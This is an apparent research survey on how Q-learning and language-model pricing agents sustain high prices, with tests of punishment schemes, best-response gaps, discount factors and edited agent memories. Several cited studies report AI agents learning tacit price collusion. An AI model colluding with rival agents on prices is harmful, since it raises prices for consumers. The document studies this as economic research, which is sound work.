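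Den Boer and his co-authors wanted experimenters to study permanent price cuts and permanent price rises before saying that agents have a reward-punishment scheme. This takes little time with frozen Q-learning agents. If one agent's price stays fixed, the other agent's next price depends only on its own last price, which can take 15 values. Its prices must start to repeat within 15 periods, so a test of that length shows everything the agent will ever do in response, but this isn't true of language models.

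A lasting forced rise makes the partner an unresponsive rival with a high price, so the experimenter can interpret the agent's response as in the tests with a constant rival.

### Does a guaranteed return rule out punishment?

The remaining dispute is whether the price war is a response to the forced cut or just the route by which prices return to where they usually settle. The table clearly shows the overshooting that Calvano and his co-authors cited against a mechanical return. After a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both agents lowered their prices to about 1.55 before prices recovered.

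Overshooting rules out only the simplest mechanical explanation, a steady drift back to the resting price, but it does show that training produced the dip. A pair of random tables would also jump away from 1.74, but to prices averaging 1.70, the middle of the grid.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso focused on the return to earlier prices and traced where each of the 225 states leads. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs (89%), every state led to the same resting point. After a forced change, trained agents returned exactly to their earlier prices in 99.2% of 5,120 trials, compared with 70% for random tables. The trained pairs had 1.1 resting points on average and the random pairs had 3.4. Chance alone explains the random pairs' average, since probability theory predicts about 3.3 resting points if each of 225 states leads to another picked at random.

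They infer that the return is not selective, so a price recovery after a cut does not show that a punishment has ended and forgiveness has begun. The evidence for this is convincing. They also argue that one would expect such a return without a punishment scheme, but this conclusion does not follow, because agents can punish a deviation while prices are returning, even if the return is certain.

If both firms in the two-price market use win-stay lose-shift, all four possible states lead back to the high price within two periods, yet at the standard discount factor a firm that cuts its price still loses more than it gains. If both use grim trigger, the market can settle at either the high or the low price, because the firms never return to the high price after a cut. Any punishment that ends in forgiveness must lead back to the usual prices, and Calvano and colleagues argue that agents that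 keep exploring could hardly cooperate without such a punishment.

A single resting point also does not show that both firms punish price cuts. In the example from den Boer and colleagues where only firm B punishes, all four states again lead back to the high price. The simplest way to discover that A never punishes is to force B to cut its price, because both firms then charge the high price in the next period and B keeps what it gained. An experimenter should therefore force a cut on each agent in turn, and count the pair as deterring price cuts only if the cut is unprofitable for each agent.

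The comparison with random tables cannot settle whether the dip is a punishment, because random tables have learned nothing. A more informative comparison would be with agents that learned to charge high prices without learning to punish. Calvano and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They trained some agents whose tables started with values far above any profit they could earn, so each price they tried fell short of its starting value and they moved on to the next. These agents ended up at high prices even when they gave almost no weight to future profits. They could respond to the previous period's prices, but a forced cut did not lead to punishment. A frozen table with memory can therefore hold a high price without producing a price war. The agents that did punish had explored at random and also gave weight to future profits, so the comparison does not show which of these differences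 produced the wars.

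## Comparing the agent with an exact best response

With both policies frozen, the experimenter can calculate the most profitable plan of any length that the agent could follow against its partner. This calculation covers price changes that the experimenter might not think to test when forcing them one at a time. The best-response gap is how much more discounted profit this plan would earn than the agent's current policy. An agent that predicted its partner's reactions accurately, and planned with those predictions, would have almost no gap.

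### Computing the gap

Once the partner's policy g is frozen, charging a in state s earns the agent π(a, g(s)) and leads to the state (a, g(s)). The highest value the agent can get from each of the 225 states satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ π(a, g(s)) + δV*(a, g(s)) ]

To solve it, the experimenter starts with any guess for the 225 values, uses the guess to compute the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. At δ = 0.95, each round shrinks the largest error by at least 5%, so about 270 rounds reduce it by a factor of a million.

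The value of the agent's own policy f satisfies the same equation without the maximum:

V_f(s) = π(f(s), g(s)) + δV_f(f(s), g(s))

The gap is V*(s) − V_f(s), usually measured from the prices where the pair has settled. Unlike the static best response, V* accounts for the partner's later reactions. The partner has to be a table or a script, but the agent could be a language model, whose profit the experimenter would measure by letting it play.

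### A two-price example

In the example from den Boer and colleagues where only firm B punishes, both firms charge the high price unless A alone charged the low price in the previous period, in which case both charge the low price. Each firm earns 0.3375 per period, worth 6.75 in total.

To find A's best plan, let v be A's value when B is about to charge the high price, and w its value when B is about to charge the low one. B charges the low price only in the period after A alone was low, so

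v = max(0.3375 + 0.95v, 0.3679 + 0.95w)

w = max(0.1180 + 0.95v, 0.2229 + 0.95v)

The solution is v = 6.75 and w = 6.64. A already earns 6.75, so its gap is zero.

B's problem is different because A charges the high price again even after B cuts. B's equation is therefore v = max(0.3375 + 0.95v, 0.3679 + 0.95v), which gives v = 7.36. B's gap is 0.61, or 9% of what it earns.

Forcing a one-period price cut would have led to the same conclusion about both firms as computing the exact best response. This holds for every pair in this market that has settled at the high price. If the partner ignores a cut, a single cut raises profit. If the partner responds with the low price, each period that earns 0.3679 is followed by one that earns at most 0.2229, so no plan earns more than holding the high price. With more prices available, a single cut can lower profit even when a longer plan would raise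 it.

### Cuts that fail and plans that pay

Suppose both firms in the standard market charge the monopoly price. If the agent cuts its price, the partner charges the Nash price for one period and then raises its price to 1.78. It keeps that price until the agent matches it, and then returns to the monopoly price.

An agent that cuts to 1.66 once and then follows its partner back up earns 6.70 in total, slightly less than the 6.75 from never cutting. But the partner punishes the cut and not the agent's failure to raise its price again, so once the partner reaches 1.78, the agent can charge 1.62 forever and earn 0.355 per period. This plan earns 7.03 in total, 4.2% more than never cutting.

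Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the exact best response for each of their 2,048 trained agents. A one-period price cut had been unprofitable in 92% of the pairs, but the best response raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, with a median gain of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 agents were playing an exact best response, and both agents did so in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

Five other pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the 2020 experiments, and their average gain was 10.4%. Better training therefore seems to reduce the gap, though five pairs are too few to show by how much.

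The size of the gains suggests that the best plans often do more than undercut the partner. An agent that charged 1.62 while its partner stayed at 1.78 would earn only about 10% more than if both charged 1.78. Many of the larger gains probably come from steering the partner to prices higher than it usually charges, or from agents that had been earning less than their partners.

### Why the 2020 check found almost no loss

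Calvano and colleagues had also compared their agents with best responses. In about half of their sessions, the agents lost nothing at the usual prices, and the average loss was 0.2%. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little from exploiting the trained agents. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a gap of 10% or more.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 calculation as a check of one-step changes, in which the agent may change one price at its usual state but must then return to its own policy. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations. This supports the reading because the equation for a fixed policy is linear, while the one for the best plan contains a maximum, which makes it nonlinear.

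Small one-step gains can add up to a large gap. In the example above, the first cut loses 0.7% if the agent then returns to its old policy, so a one-step check at the usual prices shows no gain. Once the partner is at 1.78, undercutting it for one more period before returning to the old policy gains only 0.27%. Repeating the undercut in every later period adds about 5% in total, which more than offsets the loss from the first cut.

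At a discount factor of 0.95, a plan that gains x% at every step gains up to about 20x% in total, so an average one-step gain of 0.9% could produce the 17.5%. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of about twice that, 1.8%, across all 225 states, including those the agents rarely visit. Their agents could easily have a gap of this size too, although nobody has calculated it.

If no one-step change were profitable in any state, a longer plan could not be profitable either. The 2020 figure of 0.2% covers only the usual states, so plans that pass through other states could still be profitable.

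### What the other studies checked

With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could compare each trained policy with every alternative. They ran 1,000 simulations of two Q-learning agents. In 41% both agents ended with win-stay lose-shift, in 2.4% both used grim trigger, and in 3.6% both always charged the low price. The remaining 53% or so did not reach an equilibrium, so at least one agent's policy was not a best reply to the other's. Making random exploration decline 100 times more slowly raised the combined share of win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger only to about 55%.

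Both agents charged the high price about 75% of the time, far more often than the two punishing equilibria can explain. But this test requires a best reply in every state, so it also fails pairs whose only mistakes are in states they never reach. Suppose each firm charges the low price only after a period in which the other alone was low. Neither can gain by cutting its price from the usual high level, because the other would punish the cut. But a firm that has just cut its price charges the high price while it is being punished, earning 0.1180 when it could have earned 0.2229. The pair is therefore not an equilibrium by the study's definition, even though its gap at the usual prices is zero.

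Frick checked far fewer plans for the soft actor-critic agents. Of the one-period price cuts that were unprofitable, 83% stayed unprofitable when the agent repeated the same low price for five periods, and the rest gained only hundredths of a percent. Frick describes the high prices in the successful cases as mutual best responses, but these tests don't cover plans that change price as the partner responds. An experimenter could approximate the exact gap for these agents by dividing the price range into a fine grid.

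| Study | Deviations checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, forced cuts | One-period cuts from the usual prices | Over 95% did not pay |
| Calvano and colleagues, loss calculation | Probably any one-period change at the usual prices | Average loss of 0.2% |
| Frick | A cut to the static best response, for one period or five | 36% of one-period cuts did not pay |
| den Boer and colleagues | Every alternative policy, from every state, with two prices | About 53% of pairs in no equilibrium |
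| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Every possible plan from the usual prices, with 15 prices | Average gain of 17.5% |

### Rivals that learn to exploit a trained agent

The exact calculation uses the partner's whole table, which no real competitor would have. *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) showed that a competitor can get the same information by watching prices. The paper's attacking program varies its own price until it has seen how a frozen rival responds to every pair of prices it can reach. It then finds the repeating cycle of prices with the highest average profit and steers the rival into it.

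Mapping the responses of a Q-learning agent modeled on the 2020 design took at most 1,562 periods. The attacker then earned 0.363 per period and its target 0.229. Two of these Q-learning agents trained together had earned 0.278 and 0.233, so the attacker earned about 30% more than the better of the two. The 30% figure is not directly comparable with the 17.5%, because these agents had about 25 prices to choose from and trained for at most a million periods, so each table entry was updated fewer times.

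This attacker has an opponent model in the full sense because it plans with a map of the rival's reactions. When Rocher and colleagues changed its goal to the average profit of both firms, it used the same map to choose different prices, and each firm earned 0.255. Other tests of pricing agents could therefore use the attacker as a positive control, since it is known to plan.

Its advantage depends on the target staying frozen. The researchers also ran ten rounds in which the target retrained and the attacker mapped it again. The target recovered some of its profit after retraining, but both firms' profits tended to fall over time.

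A firm can earn more than a Q-learning rival without an opponent model. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a method that keeps a running score for each price and charges the high-scoring ones more often, without looking at the rival's prices. At a discount factor of 0.9999, switching from Q-learning to Exp3 against a Q-learning rival raised a firm's discounted profit index from 0.49 to 0.62 and lowered the rival's from 0.49 to 0.26. But the Q-learning agents were still choosing at random in more than 70% of the periods that mattered for this result, so Exp3 was mostly finding a good price against random ones.

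### Punishing policies written by hand

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote reactive and grim rules by hand, which shows that a table with one period of memory can represent a punishment scheme. The table's simplicity therefore can't explain any failure of the trained agents to learn one. When plotted, the handwritten rules form clean bands of high and low prices, while the trained tables look patchy.

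But the hand-written rules don't show that trial and error could find such a scheme, or that the patchy tables contain no punishment. A few entries near the usual prices are enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable, even if the rest of the table is disorderly.

The researchers also compared how each trained agent responded to its rival's last price with the static best response to that price. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. But an agent that correctly predicted its rival's reactions would often depart from the static best response too, so a weak correlation is not evidence against an opponent model.

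The grim rule also shows why a zero gap is poor evidence of planning. If two agents use it and treat any price below the monopoly price as a deviation, neither can do better than keep charging the monopoly price, because the other would respond to a cut by charging the Nash price forever. Both therefore have a gap of zero at their usual prices, though neither agent's table contains a prediction. Two agents that always charge the Nash price also have a gap of zero, and they never retaliate.

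### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

A large gap shows that the agent has not found the best plan against its partner, but it does not rule out planning. The agent may look too few periods ahead, or predict its partner's reactions wrongly because it has rarely seen them.

One such situation is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens, but they may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes.

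In the example where the partner returns to 1.78 after one period of punishment, suppose the agent instead believes that its partner would respond to a cut by charging the Nash price forever. It then values a cut to 1.66 at only 4.65, so it keeps the monopoly price and earns 6.75. Its partner also keeps the monopoly price, so the agent never sees evidence against its belief. The agent therefore has a gap of 4.2% from the exact best response even though it is planning.

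Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest, as an interpretation rather than a theorem, that their trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. They attribute this equilibrium to inaccurate values for states the agents rarely visit. They expected finer price grids to make the problem worse, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more states. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 200 without adding training, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. This result fits their account, but also any other in which the agents need more practice to learn to cooperate.

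The comparison with beliefs is loose for a Q-learning agent, because its table contains no predictions about its partner. Also, many of its values for unusual prices were learned early in training, so they are out of date rather than entirely untested.

A planner with a wrong belief and a Q-learning agent with outdated values in its table can therefore have the same gap. To tell them apart, an experimenter could show the agent a record in which the partner keeps its price at 1.78 while someone undercuts it. A planner that can read the record could start exploiting the partner at once, while a Q-learning agent would first have to try the lower price itself and update its table.

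## Changing the discount factor or the time horizon

An agent that holds its price to avoid a price war, or fights one to change what its rival does next, should stop when later profits no longer count. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train new agents with a different discount factor δ, which shows whether later profits affected what the agents learned. Others take an agent that can already set prices and tell it that the future matters less, which shows whether the agent considers later profits when it chooses. Only the second experiment resembles outcome devaluation, where a rat learns to press a lever for food before the food loses its value.

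A frozen Q-learning agent cannot take the second test, because it no longer uses δ.

### What a planner should do

On the 15-price grid, the prices closest to the monopoly price, the best one-period cut and the Nash price are 1.93, 1.66 and 1.47. Each firm earns 0.3375 per period if both charge 1.93 and 0.2202 if both charge 1.47. A firm that cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns 0.4140. The threshold formula for grim trigger then gives

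δ ≥ (0.4140 − 0.3375)/(0.4140 − 0.2202) = 0.0765/0.1938 ≈ 0.39.

Calvano and colleagues also put the threshold at about 40%. It is higher than in the two-price market because a firm that undercuts can now choose a price more profitable than the Nash price.

A planner facing a grim-trigger rival at 1.93 should hold its price if δ is above 0.39 and cut to 1.66 if δ is lower. At δ = 0.3, for example, cutting is worth 0.508 in total and holding is worth 0.482.

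Two planners that can choose which price to support need not give up on high prices below 0.39. A lower price leaves less to gain from undercutting, so less patient firms can support it:

| Price both firms charge | Profit index (0 at Nash, 1 at monopoly) | Lowest δ at which grim trigger supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.93 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 1.85 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 1.78 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

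A shorter punishment raises the threshold, as in the two-price market. If the rival answers a cut by charging 1.47 for one period and then returns to 1.93, holding 1.93 is worthwhile only when δ is at least 0.0765/0.1173, or about 0.65. With two periods of punishment, the threshold is about 0.45.

In a known last period there are no later profits to protect, so a planner should charge the static best response to the price it expects from its rival. Two planners who know this about each other will expect low prices in the last period whatever happens before it. Cutting in the period before that therefore doesn't reduce their later profits, and the same argument, called backward induction, carries back to the first period. It does not apply against a scripted grim-trigger rival, which keeps its price high until the agent cuts. Without discounting, the best plan against that rival is to cut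 only in the last period.

### Retraining Q-learning agents

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues trained new pairs of agents at many values of the discount factor δ. The average profit index fell smoothly from over 0.80 at high δ to 0.16 at δ = 0.35. A score of 0.16 is close to competitive pricing, because two agents that both charged the grid price just above the Nash price would score about 0.12.

The fall in profits shows that later profits affected what the agents learned, but it began well before the monopoly price became impossible to sustain with grim trigger. At δ = 0.35, grim trigger could still support a price of 1.85 and a profit index of 0.97. Shorter punishments could explain part of this, since they require more patience to sustain the same price. Cooperation may also be harder to learn by trial and error when its advantage is small.

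Below 0.35 the profit index rose again slightly, although less patient agents should compete harder. The researchers' explanation is that δ also changes how fast the agents learn. When a pair has settled on constant prices, the state repeats every period, and each Q-learning update closes a share α(1 − δ) of the gap between the stored value of the usual price and its long-run value. With α at 0.15, this share is 0.75% at δ = 0.95, 9.75% at δ = 0.35 and 15% at δ = 0. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 therefore makes the stored value adjust 13 times as fast, and fast adjustment can disrupt learning while the rival is still experimenting.

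Retrained agents thus differ in learning speed as well as patience. An experimenter could lower α to compensate, but this would equalize the speeds only for entries like the one in the example.

### High prices that survive impatience

Other researchers had found that Q-learning agents could charge high prices even when they cared only about current profit. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues compared two ways of exploring to find out why. In their market, the products were identical, and all customers bought from the cheaper seller and would pay at most 2. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the agents again had 15 prices to choose from. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

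One group of agents explored at random, as in 2020. The other started with the inflated table values described earlier, a method called optimistic initialization.

The first comparison used agents with no memory, which cannot punish anyone. Those that explored at random almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest price above cost, and never ended more than one grid step higher. With 100 prices to choose from, they settled almost exactly at cost. The optimistic agents settled well above cost. When agents combined the two methods, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

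In the second comparison, the agents had one period of memory. With the discount factor δ close to 0, the optimistic agents still charged high prices and the random explorers still competed. As δ rose, the random explorers charged higher prices and eventually earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. These patient agents were also the ones that punished forced price cuts.

If agents retrained with a discount factor (δ) close to 0 still charge high prices, those prices cannot depend on the threat of a price war, so retraining can rule out deterrence. The test provides much weaker evidence if prices fall as δ falls, because a table of learned values that doesn't predict the opponent's behavior also reflects the discounted profit lost in a price war.

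### A pattern that resembles strategy

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested a less obvious prediction about patience. Demand in this market is randomly high or low, and both firms see which before setting prices. Undercutting earns more when demand is high, but the price war that follows costs the same on average. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) therefore predicted that firms with too little patience will lower their prices when demand is high, to reduce the temptation to undercut.

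Ye trained Q-learning agents at 40 values of the discount factor δ, from 0.60 to 0.99. For δ between about 0.70 and 0.85, the most common pattern was, surprisingly, lower prices when demand was high. This pattern appeared in 49% of sessions at δ = 0.76. The average price in those sessions was 2.11 when demand was low and 1.05 when it was high, although the monopoly prices were 3 and 5, respectively.

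Two of Ye's results count against the impression that the agents understood when undercutting is tempting. Forced price cuts were profitable about 55% of the time in these sessions, so punishment did not reliably protect the prices. The theory also predicts this pattern only when δ is below 0.583. Ye tested only higher values, and the agents showed the pattern at values where the theory predicts higher prices in periods of high demand.

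At δ = 0.96 the most common pattern was a constant price, 2.66 on average, whatever the demand. Punishment worked better here, with the smallest possible undercut profitable 17% of the time when demand was low and 31% when it was high. The theory predicts that such patient firms will charge more when demand is high. Ye suggests that the agents didn't because they remembered the last prices but not the demand at the time. When Ye added past demand to their memory, 57% of sessions had higher prices in periods of high demand. The effect of patience on learned prices can therefore depend on what the agents can remember.

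### Agents trained on markets that end

In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025) changed the horizon instead of δ. Their agents trained on markets that always lasted 20 periods, modeled on two airlines selling a limited number of seats before departure. Some agents used a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, and others used proximal policy optimization, which adjusts the policy directly.

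Backward induction rules out high prices in such a market, yet both kinds of agent learned to charge them. On a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), the deep Q-networks averaged 0.23 late in training and the other agents 0.43. The deep Q-networks raised their prices gradually during each market and cut them near the end. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that these agents can learn that nobody will punish a late price cut, without extending that reasoning back to the first period.

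The agents didn't need to reason about the end to learn this. In period 20, a price affects only that period's profit, so ordinary trial and error teaches an agent to cut. The late cut is also poor evidence that a threat had been holding prices up earlier. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price in period 1 or period 9, the other reacted only slightly, and the agent that cut broke even over the whole market.

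Agents trained on longer markets charged higher prices. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the greater opportunity to punish, but longer markets also give agents more practice if the number of training markets stays the same.

A better test of planning would change the market's closing date after training. If the experimenter announced that the market would close after period 15, a planner facing a cooperative rival would cut its price in that period. These networks take in the current period and the remaining seats but have no input for a new closing date, so they would follow their usual schedule.

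### Telling a language model how patient to be

Researchers can give a language model a new horizon without retraining it. Keppo and colleagues stated the discount factor δ in the prompt and told each agent to maximize its discounted profit. They ran each combination of patient (δ = 0.95) and short-sighted (δ = 0) agents ten times, using the same DeepSeek model as in their other experiments.

| Pair | Average price | Compared with the Nash price |
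|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% higher |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% higher |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About the same |

These agents came close to what a planner would do at δ = 0. Two short-sighted agents found the Nash price without knowing the demand formula. In the mixed run reported in detail, the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60 against a rival at 1.65. The static best response was about 1.55, but charging 1.60 instead lowered the agent's profit by only about 1%.

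In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5 mini, run five times per pair, prices moved in the same direction but to levels that made little sense. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, so far above the monopoly price that each would earn only about 0.24 per period, barely more than at the Nash price. Two short-sighted agents averaged 1.05, just above cost, where each earns about 0.023. Either one could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about 1.33, as an agent that cares only about current profit should.

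In another condition, Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, and the agents priced at 1.04. The model may have treated δ = 0 as a similar instruction to compete hard. A price drop alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has worked out what a shorter horizon implies.

The experiment used only two values of δ, both far from any threshold, so it cannot show whether the agents would switch at the threshold. It measured prices in ordinary play without forcing a price cut, so we don't know whether the short-sighted agents would have retaliated against one. Keppo and colleagues say their design does not try to separate reasoning from recall of training data.

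### Games that may end after any round

A chance that the game will end has the same effect as discounting. If the game ends after each round with probability p, a player who cares about total points should act as if δ were 1 − p. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They stated the probability of ending in the prompt and set it at 10%, 25% or 75% in different tournaments.

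Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other 0. Grim trigger can support cooperation if the discount factor δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The three tournaments correspond to δ values of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.25, so a planner facing a grim-trigger partner should cooperate in the first two and defect in the third.

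| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini behaved roughly as a planner would, while OpenAI's model cooperated most when games were likely to be shortest. But OpenAI's model may not have been responding to the horizon. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, about three quarters of all moves are first moves, made before the partner has done anything to retaliate against. A fixed rule that starts by cooperating and retaliates later will therefore appear more cooperative in shorter games. This can't explain Gemini's result, so Gemini must have changed its first move.

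Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The mix of opponents also changed as successful strategies multiplied, and Gemini and its copies made up two thirds of the players by the end of the 75% tournament. The game also limits what the result can show about price wars because, as in the two-price market, a defection could be either a punishment or simply the most profitable move that round.

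The models also explained each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning affected their choices. When the game had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled decisions whose explanations mentioned the horizon and in 82% of the others. The horizon does seem to have influenced Gemini's choices, but its reasoning about the horizon was not always correct. In one of these explanations, Gemini treated the 25% chance as a reason to prioritize short-term points, although a δ of 0.75 is well above the threshold.

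### The same horizon in different words

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared six language models with people, using a design from an earlier experiment on human cooperation. Some games continued with a stated probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Others had a known length of 1, 2 or 4 rounds, the average lengths that those probabilities produce. With the payoffs used, the grim-trigger threshold was (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54.

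| | People cooperated | Models cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| Continues with probability 0 | 9% | 33% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Continues with probability 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |
| Continues with probability 0.75 | 38% | 38% |

People cooperated more when the continuation probability rose from 0.5 to 0.75, crossing the threshold, but the models did not. The first two rows describe the same game, since a game that continues with probability 0 lasts exactly one round. People treated the two descriptions alike, while the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned continuation.

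That difference came almost entirely from two Claude models. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38% of the time in the one-round game and 100% of the time in the equivalent game with a continuation probability of 0. The other four models averaged about 9% in both games, and two of them, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, almost never cooperated in any condition. Their defection isn't necessarily a mistake, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who always defects, however patient the players are.

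More recent models have shown a similar lack of response. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2 in several games where cooperation is costly, and reports that their behavior in repeated games did not depend on the continuation probability. In a version that relied on players' reputations, cooperation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, even though that should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

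### Telling calculation from textbook advice

A language model's training data probably includes many instances of the advice that people should cooperate in long relationships and look after themselves in short ones. The model can repeat this advice without calculating what will happen in the game it is playing, so a useful test needs cases where the advice and the calculation lead to different choices.

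One such case keeps δ fixed at 0.5 and changes the rival's punishment. The experimenter tells the agent that the rival will charge 1.93 until the agent undercuts it, and that each period's profit counts half as much as the previous period's. One group learns that the rival would respond to an undercut by charging 1.47 forever. The other group learns that the rival would charge 1.47 for one period and then return to 1.93. Holding the price is worth 0.675 in total against either rival. Undercutting is worth 0.634 against the first rival, and undercutting at every opportunity is worth 0.699 against the second. An agent that plans should therefore hold against the first and undercut the second, but an agent that follows general advice about horizons would treat them alike.

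The experimenter can vary δ to see where the agent switches. The switch should come near 0.39 against the first rival and near 0.65 against the second. Language models' answers vary between runs, so each value of δ needs many fresh runs. Mistakes very close to a threshold mean little because the two choices are worth almost the same there. Some models may recall the threshold formula from a textbook, but a model that applies it correctly to new payoffs is still choosing by predicted results.

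The two also differ on retaliation. Suppose the rival has just cut its price, and the agent knows the rival will charge 1.93 next period whatever the agent does now. A patient agent might still charge 1.47 to discourage future cuts, if the rival's later prices depend on its response. An agent with δ = 0 should charge 1.66, which earns the most immediately. Impatience should therefore raise the price after a cut, whereas following the usual advice about short horizons would lower it. The short-sighted GPT-5 mini agents, which priced close to cost, might well fail this test.

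Unfamiliar wording makes it harder for a model to recognize the problem. Zheng and colleagues told the models that they were undergraduates taking part in a research project, which closely resembles published experiments. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) instead called the two moves blue and yellow and did not name the game. A pricing experiment could similarly present profits as a table of points, with no mention of firms, competition or price wars. It could also express the same δ either as a chance that the game will end or as a decline in the value of later points. An agent that calculates should respond the same way to both.

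Last-period tests also require checking whether the agent knows when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, although the prompts did not say so. The models kept cooperating in 89 to 95% of their valid responses through the final round. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction prediction of constant defection. The corrected version withdrew the comparison because that prediction applies only when players know which round is the last.

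In a price-war test, the experimenter could have the rival cut its price in period 9 and announce that it will charge 1.93 in period 10. The experimenter would tell some agents that the market closes after period 10, and others that it continues and the rival will respond to their prices. If the market is about to close, an agent that retaliates only for later profits should charge 1.66 in period 10, because charging 1.47 would give up profit in that period with no later profit to gain. The words "last period" could trigger a learned response, as they may have done with people, so some prompts should give only the closing date and let the agent work out which period is last.

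## Editing the agent's memory and written plans

A pricing agent's only information about its rival is in its memory, which may hold just the last pair of prices or, for a language model, a long record and written notes. An experimenter can edit this memory while leaving the market, the rival and the agent's goal unchanged. If the agent follows a fixed rule, an edit should change its behavior only when it affects the rule's trigger. An agent with an opponent model should also react to edits that don't affect the trigger but change how it should expect the rival to respond.

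### Four edits and their predictions

The table compares an agent that follows a fixed rule of retaliating when the rival's last price was low with an agent that predicts the rival's reactions from the whole record.

| Edit | Fixed rule | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the record to the latest period | No change | Price may change, because the evidence about the rival's reactions is gone |
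| Erase a cut the rival has just made | No retaliation | No retaliation, unless something else reveals the cut |
| Insert a recent cut that never happened | Retaliation | Retaliation if the agent predicts that it will pay |
| Replace the notes about the rival | No change, unless the notes contain the rule | Price follows the new prediction |

Editing older parts of the agent's record works better than erasing or inserting a recent price cut. A recent cut both triggers the retaliation rule and gives the agent information about the rival, so changing it seldom separates opponent modeling from conditioned retaliation. Suppose both firms have charged 1.93 for the last 20 periods, and the record also contains several earlier periods in which the agent cut its price to 1.66. In one version of the record, the rival stayed at 1.93 after each cut. In the other, the rival responded to each cut by charging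 1.47 for one period and then returned to 1.93.

At a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that uses this evidence should cut to 1.66 after reading the first version and hold at 1.93 after reading the second. A rule that looks only at recent prices treats the two versions alike. An agent that copies whichever price earned the most in a single period also treats them alike, because the cuts were equally profitable in both. If the experimenter deletes the earlier periods, the first agent should treat the two versions alike too.

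The parts of a false record have to be consistent with each other. In the market that Fish and colleagues used for language models, an agent charging 1.78 sells 41.4 units when its rival also charges 1.78, but 30.2 units when the rival cuts its price to 1.62. If the experimenter erases the cut from the price history but leaves the sales figures, the agent can still infer from the drop in its own sales that something happened.

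### Why editing a table only looks up a price

A frozen Q-learning policy with one period of memory is a list of 225 prices, one for each pair of prices the two firms could have charged last period. Editing the memory selects a different pair, and the agent charges the price listed for that pair. The experimenter could look up that price without running the market. A forced cut by the rival and a false record of the same cut produce the same first response, because both put the agent in the same state.

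The later prices differ because the rival's memory is still correct. Suppose two agents have settled at 1.78, and the experimenter gives agent A a false record in which agent B charged 1.66. Going by the average responses to the forced cuts of 2020, A would charge about 1.54. B would see an unprovoked cut and drop to about 1.54 in the following period, so the false record would start a price war.

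Erasing a real cut by B from A's memory would only delay the price war. A would charge 1.78 for one more period. But B remembers its own cut and would typically charge about 1.55 next, and A would respond to that. To prevent the war, the experimenter would have to erase the cut from both memories.

These edits can reveal whether a table contains a punishment. A false record of a price cut would make a grim-trigger agent switch to the Nash price, but would not change prices under what Chica and colleagues call naive collusion, where firms charge the high price whatever happens.

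The edits cannot show whether the agent predicts anything, because a perfect planner and a fully accurate table would charge the same prices. Evidence about the type of rival could distinguish the two, but a one-period state cannot store it.

Such evidence can change the stored values of a table-based agent that is still learning, but only slowly, because each false experience changes one entry. An agent with an opponent model could use the same evidence to re-evaluate every price at once.

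### High prices without access to the rival's past price

To study agents that cannot see their rival's past prices, researchers have mostly trained new ones with less memory. An agent that sees only its own last price has a frozen policy of the form

p₁(t) = f(p₁(t−1)),

and an agent with no memory always charges the same price. The rival's price appears in neither policy, so the agent's future prices are the same whether or not the rival cuts. The rival therefore loses nothing later by undercutting. If the agent always charges 1.78 in the standard market, its rival can earn 10% more in every period by charging 1.61. When two such agents both keep their prices high, they are missing an opportunity to earn more, and no threat explains it. This argument requires frozen policies, because a learning agent can still react to a cut through its own lower profit.

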